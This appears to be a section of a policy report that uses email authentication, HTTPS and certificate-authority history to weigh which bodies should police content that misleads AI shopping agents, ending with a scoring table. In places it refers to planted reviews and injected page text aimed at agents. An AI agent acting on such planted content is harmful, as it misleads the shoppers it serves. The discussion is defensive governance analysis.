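Email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Engineers developed three remedies. SPF, published as an IETF specification in 2006, lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM, which followed in 2007, adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC, which a group of email companies and large senders released in 2012, lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails these checks.

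For years, many businesses set up only some of this or none of it, because their email usually arrived anyway. That changed when Google and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that bulk senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. If a sender didn't comply, Gmail could reject its messages or put them in the spam folder.

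Google later reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65 per cent, which meant 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. But Google counted unauthenticated messages, not scams, and scammers can authenticate their own domains. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for Outlook.com in 2025. Bandara and colleagues conclude that the three standards reduced some kinds of abuse but moved attackers elsewhere.

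The mailbox providers also used their power in ways that harmed people who had no say in the rules. In April 2014, Yahoo used DMARC to tell other providers to reject any message from a Yahoo address that failed the checks. Mailing lists forward their members' messages through their own servers, often with small changes, so genuine messages from Yahoo users failed. List operators, many of them volunteers, had to find workarounds.

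Agent developers could try the same approach by having their agents refuse to buy from shops that don't label visitors' reviews. They would have less leverage than Google did, because people can still visit the jacket shop themselves, whereas a business can't email a Gmail user without going through Gmail.

Software can check an email signature with certainty, but it can't tell whether a shop wrote its own "customer" reviews. Signed requests from agents are more like signed email, with the site's network provider in the mailbox provider's role. If a few large providers refused unsigned requests, most developers would probably start signing theirs, including those that took no part in writing the standard.

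### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right domain. The site needs a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms that the site's operator controls the domain. Operators once usually had to buy certificates and install them by hand. At the end of 2015, only about 40 per cent of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted.

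In December 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt opened its free, automated certificate service to the public. Its founders included people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan. From January 2017, Chrome marked unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Let's Encrypt reported in February 2020 that 81 per cent of page loads were encrypted, up from 58 per cent in June 2017. It was serving about 192 million websites on a budget of $3.35 million a year from donors and sponsors, or less than two cents a site. Bandara and colleagues add that hosting companies did much to spread encryption, because they could set it up for their customers.

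The order probably helped, because if Chrome had warned about every unencrypted page in 2015, people would have seen the warning on most of the web and might have learned to ignore it. A comparable plan for agents would start by adding a free review label to popular shop software. Once most honest shops had the label, agents could begin to warn users about shops without it.

The browser's padlock showed that a site's connection was encrypted, but many people took it as a sign that they could trust the site. A dishonest site can also be encrypted, and scammers got free certificates as easily as anyone else. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023, after its research showed how widely people misunderstood it. A badge for "agent-safe" shops would invite the same mistake.

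### Certificate authorities

The browser's check depends on certificate authorities being honest and competent. If an authority issues a false certificate for a bank's domain, a criminal can impersonate the bank. Each major browser therefore relies on a list of accepted authorities, and an authority removed from the main lists loses most of the value of its certificates to customers.

In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone then used one to spy on Gmail users, mainly in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month.

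Symantec was much harder to remove because so many sites used its certificates. In 2017, Google accused it of improperly issuing at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec disputed this and put the number at 127. Chrome phased out the old certificates, finishing in October 2018, so that sites had time to replace them. Symantec had sold its certificate business by then. A search company that wanted to penalise a large marketplace for misleading agents would face a similar problem, since its users would notice if the marketplace disappeared from the search results.

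Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on many of their rules in a shared forum, but the browser makers have more power. In 2019, most of the authorities that voted rejected a proposal to shorten the life of certificates to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would require the shorter life anyway. The authorities had to comply, since few customers would buy certificates that didn't work on an iPhone.

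Public evidence has made this power easier to check. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where a bank can look for certificates for its site that it didn't request. A public log of the prices that shops showed to agents would similarly let an honest shop dispute a penalty, and let researchers look for shops that broke the rule without being penalized.

The comparison doesn't extend to ordinary websites, because browser makers can demand an audit from each of the dozens of authorities they supervise but couldn't do this for hundreds of millions of sites. It does suit smaller groups of companies that vouch for others, such as registries of agents, firms that inspect shops and laboratories that sign product reviews.

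### Who people think should decide

Gabriel Brito argued for better-behaved agents at the November 2025 session on agentic browsing. The best argument for making agent developers responsible is that they can act without anyone else's consent, and their work protects users even on dishonest sites. Another participant suggested adding a second agent whose only job is to protect the user, and a third wondered whether agents running on people's own devices would serve them better than agents controlled by a company.

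The strongest objection, from another participant, is that any limit still allows some choices the user wouldn't want, such as the £95 jacket. Each developer also protects only its own users.

Victor Huang preferred to treat the agent and the browser as separate, so that the browser could enforce fixed rules on an unpredictable agent. Another participant thought an "outer envelope" of such rules, such as a list of sites the agent may use for a given request, would remove a large share of attacks. Benjamin VanderSloot questioned who would be defending whom, because it sounded to him as if the browser had to protect the user from the browser. His doubt is most serious when one company makes both the agent and the browser.

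Johann Hofmann asked how companies could work together instead of each making its own effort. The case for agreeing on standards first is that the jacket shop could then label its reviews once for every agent. Marro and colleagues argue that published rules would also let sites check whether a visitor follows the rules instead of whether it is automated.

Their proposal needs agent developers to build the rules into their software and site operators to keep their files up to date. Do Not Track shows what can happen when only one side does its part. AramZS, the publisher's developer at the W3C session, saw the same problem with labels for agents, saying "Incentives don't align."

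Google and Microsoft have in effect adopted the view that platforms should police content, by adding rules against AI manipulation to their search policies. A marketplace can do more than a search engine, because it can remove a planted review before any agent reads it. But a platform that controls what agents see can also use that power for its own benefit. Pattison and colleagues fear that platforms will shut out other companies' agents and steer people toward their own. They report that the head of product at X threatened to ban people who experimented with automated access.

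Pattison and colleagues want legislators to act after a public debate and before private deals settle the question. Their proposals are about agents' access to sites, but the same argument applies to manipulation. They think legislation would work better than rules from the Federal Trade Commission, because appeals courts struck down two of the commission's major rules in 2025. US competition law is little help because it rarely requires a company to help its rivals. Legislators can write new rules for a new technology, and Pattison and colleagues consider disclosure duties the most realistic place to start. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on AI agents in June 2026.

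Global Privacy Control is the best evidence against relying on regulators alone. The law was clear, compliance was easy to test and California imposed penalties, yet fewer than half of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues checked fully complied. A ban on content that misleads AI agents would be harder to test and would cover many sellers abroad.

In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, published in June 2026, Bandara and colleagues advise companies not to wait for agreement. They expect it to take years because the parties want incompatible things. AI companies benefit from open access to the web, while publishers want control and payment. Network providers benefit from controlling agents' access. Regulators want more accountability than the others will offer voluntarily.

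Their plan therefore begins with steps that need no standards body. Publishers would add a file called agents.txt that states their terms, and expand their llms.txt files. Developers would add a description of the agent to each request. Industry groups would later agree on payment and content formats, and formal standards would come last. OAuth, which lets people use one account to log in to another service, is a precedent for this order. Companies developed it together before the IETF made it a standard.

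A publisher's file has no effect until agents read it, and it isn't clear that they look for llms.txt. Early adopters may also not be the most honest publishers, because a shop that wants to mislead agents has a good reason to publish files for them before its competitors do.

### Who is missing from the discussion

Others are likely to make the rules for small publishers. Bandara and colleagues note that the *New York Times* has engineers who could build a separate version of its site for agents, while an independent journalist with a WordPress blog does not. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2026) reports that TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told California's privacy regulator that small businesses can find signals "technically difficult even with genuine compliance intent", because they often rely on other companies'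 software. The problem is real, though TechNet's members may have their own reasons to prefer lighter rules.

Bandara and colleagues propose that WordPress, Substack and similar services build in the new features so that their customers don't have to. The free certificates suggest that this can work. Such services can also be involved early, as when Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, helped develop Global Privacy Control. However, small publishers then depend on their service's default settings, much as shops depend on those of their network providers. A fair rule would let publishers change the settings and would not penalise them until their service offered a free way to comply.

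Many countries have even less influence. A shop in Nairobi that sells abroad may have to follow rules made by Brussels, California and Google, and its owner has no vote on any of them. One place's rules sometimes benefit people elsewhere. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) predicts that the state's browser law will make it easier for consumers across the US to protect their data. But the same signal that is a binding request in California has an uncertain legal status in the EU. At the California regulator's August 2026 session, one speaker asked who should determine what the signal means.

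Outside companies have also overruled governments. In 2019, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan's government had told people to install, because the government could use it to read their private traffic. That protected people in Kazakhstan, but it shows how much power a few browser makers have over a country. The EU has tried to limit this power with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from providers its member states supervise. Security researchers objected that the law could make it harder for browsers to remove a bad provider.

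Both large scans for injections also missed text in many languages. A rule-setter that relies on such scans will know least about attacks on people who shop in languages like Swahili or Bengali, and its filters may wrongly flag more legitimate pages in those languages.

Users have the most at stake but seldom take part. At the W3C session, Wendy Seltzer asked how to get users to see the controls as protections rather than obstacles. Another participant warned that people would be frustrated if they could see something on a page that their agent couldn't. A shopper whose agent had misled her could have helped to address both points.

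Consumer groups need more than an invitation to help set rules. Staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, helped edit the Do Not Track documents, but the advertising industry could still withdraw. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped develop Global Privacy Control, and California law then gave users a right that companies had to respect. Advocates for people who use agents would have more influence if those people had a similar right and the advocates had money for technical staff. Rule-setters could also test their proposals on ordinary shoppers, including blind users and older people, and publish the complaints they receive.

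### Scoring the candidates

These scores are judgments, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good).

| Candidate | Knowledge of attacks | Reach | Power to enforce | Freedom from conflicts | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | 2: see attacks on their own agents | 1: cover many sites but only their own users | 1: can drop a shop, which keeps its other customers | 0: would judge their own products | 1: users can leave but rarely notice manipulation | 2: can update an agent quickly |
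| Browser makers | 2: can test pages and agents together | 1: miss agents that don't use their browser | 2: can block actions and warn users | 0: some also sell agents or advertising | 1: discuss some rules publicly but can decide alone | 2: can update browsers automatically |
| Standards bodies | 2: can combine their members' knowledge | 1: anyone may adopt a standard, but nobody has to | 0: can't penalise anyone | 1: rivals check one another, but all have products at stake | 1: publish drafts, but few users take part | 0: often take years |
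| Search engines and other platforms | 1: see pages and posts but not always what agents do next | 1: control only their own results or posts | 2: can demote or remove content | 0: may compete with the sites and agents they judge | 0: mostly hear appeals against their own decisions | 2: can change their policies at once |
| Regulators | 0: depend on evidence from others | 1: cover most companies at home but few abroad | 2: can impose fines and duties | 2: sell no agents, though companies lobby them | 2: usually consult the public, and courts can overrule them | 0: need months or years |
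| Publishers acting alone | 1: know their own pages but few attacks elsewhere | 0: cover only their own sites | 0: can only refuse visitors | 0: benefit from terms that favour them | 0: give users no say | 2: can publish a file today |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because a high score on one test can't always make up for a zero on another. Do Not Track had support in every major browser and still failed for lack of enforcement. Regulators score best on conflicts and accountability, where most companies score poorly, but regulators are slow and need evidence from the companies. No candidate scores 2 for reach, so a rule that covers most agents and most sites will need several candidates to cooperate.
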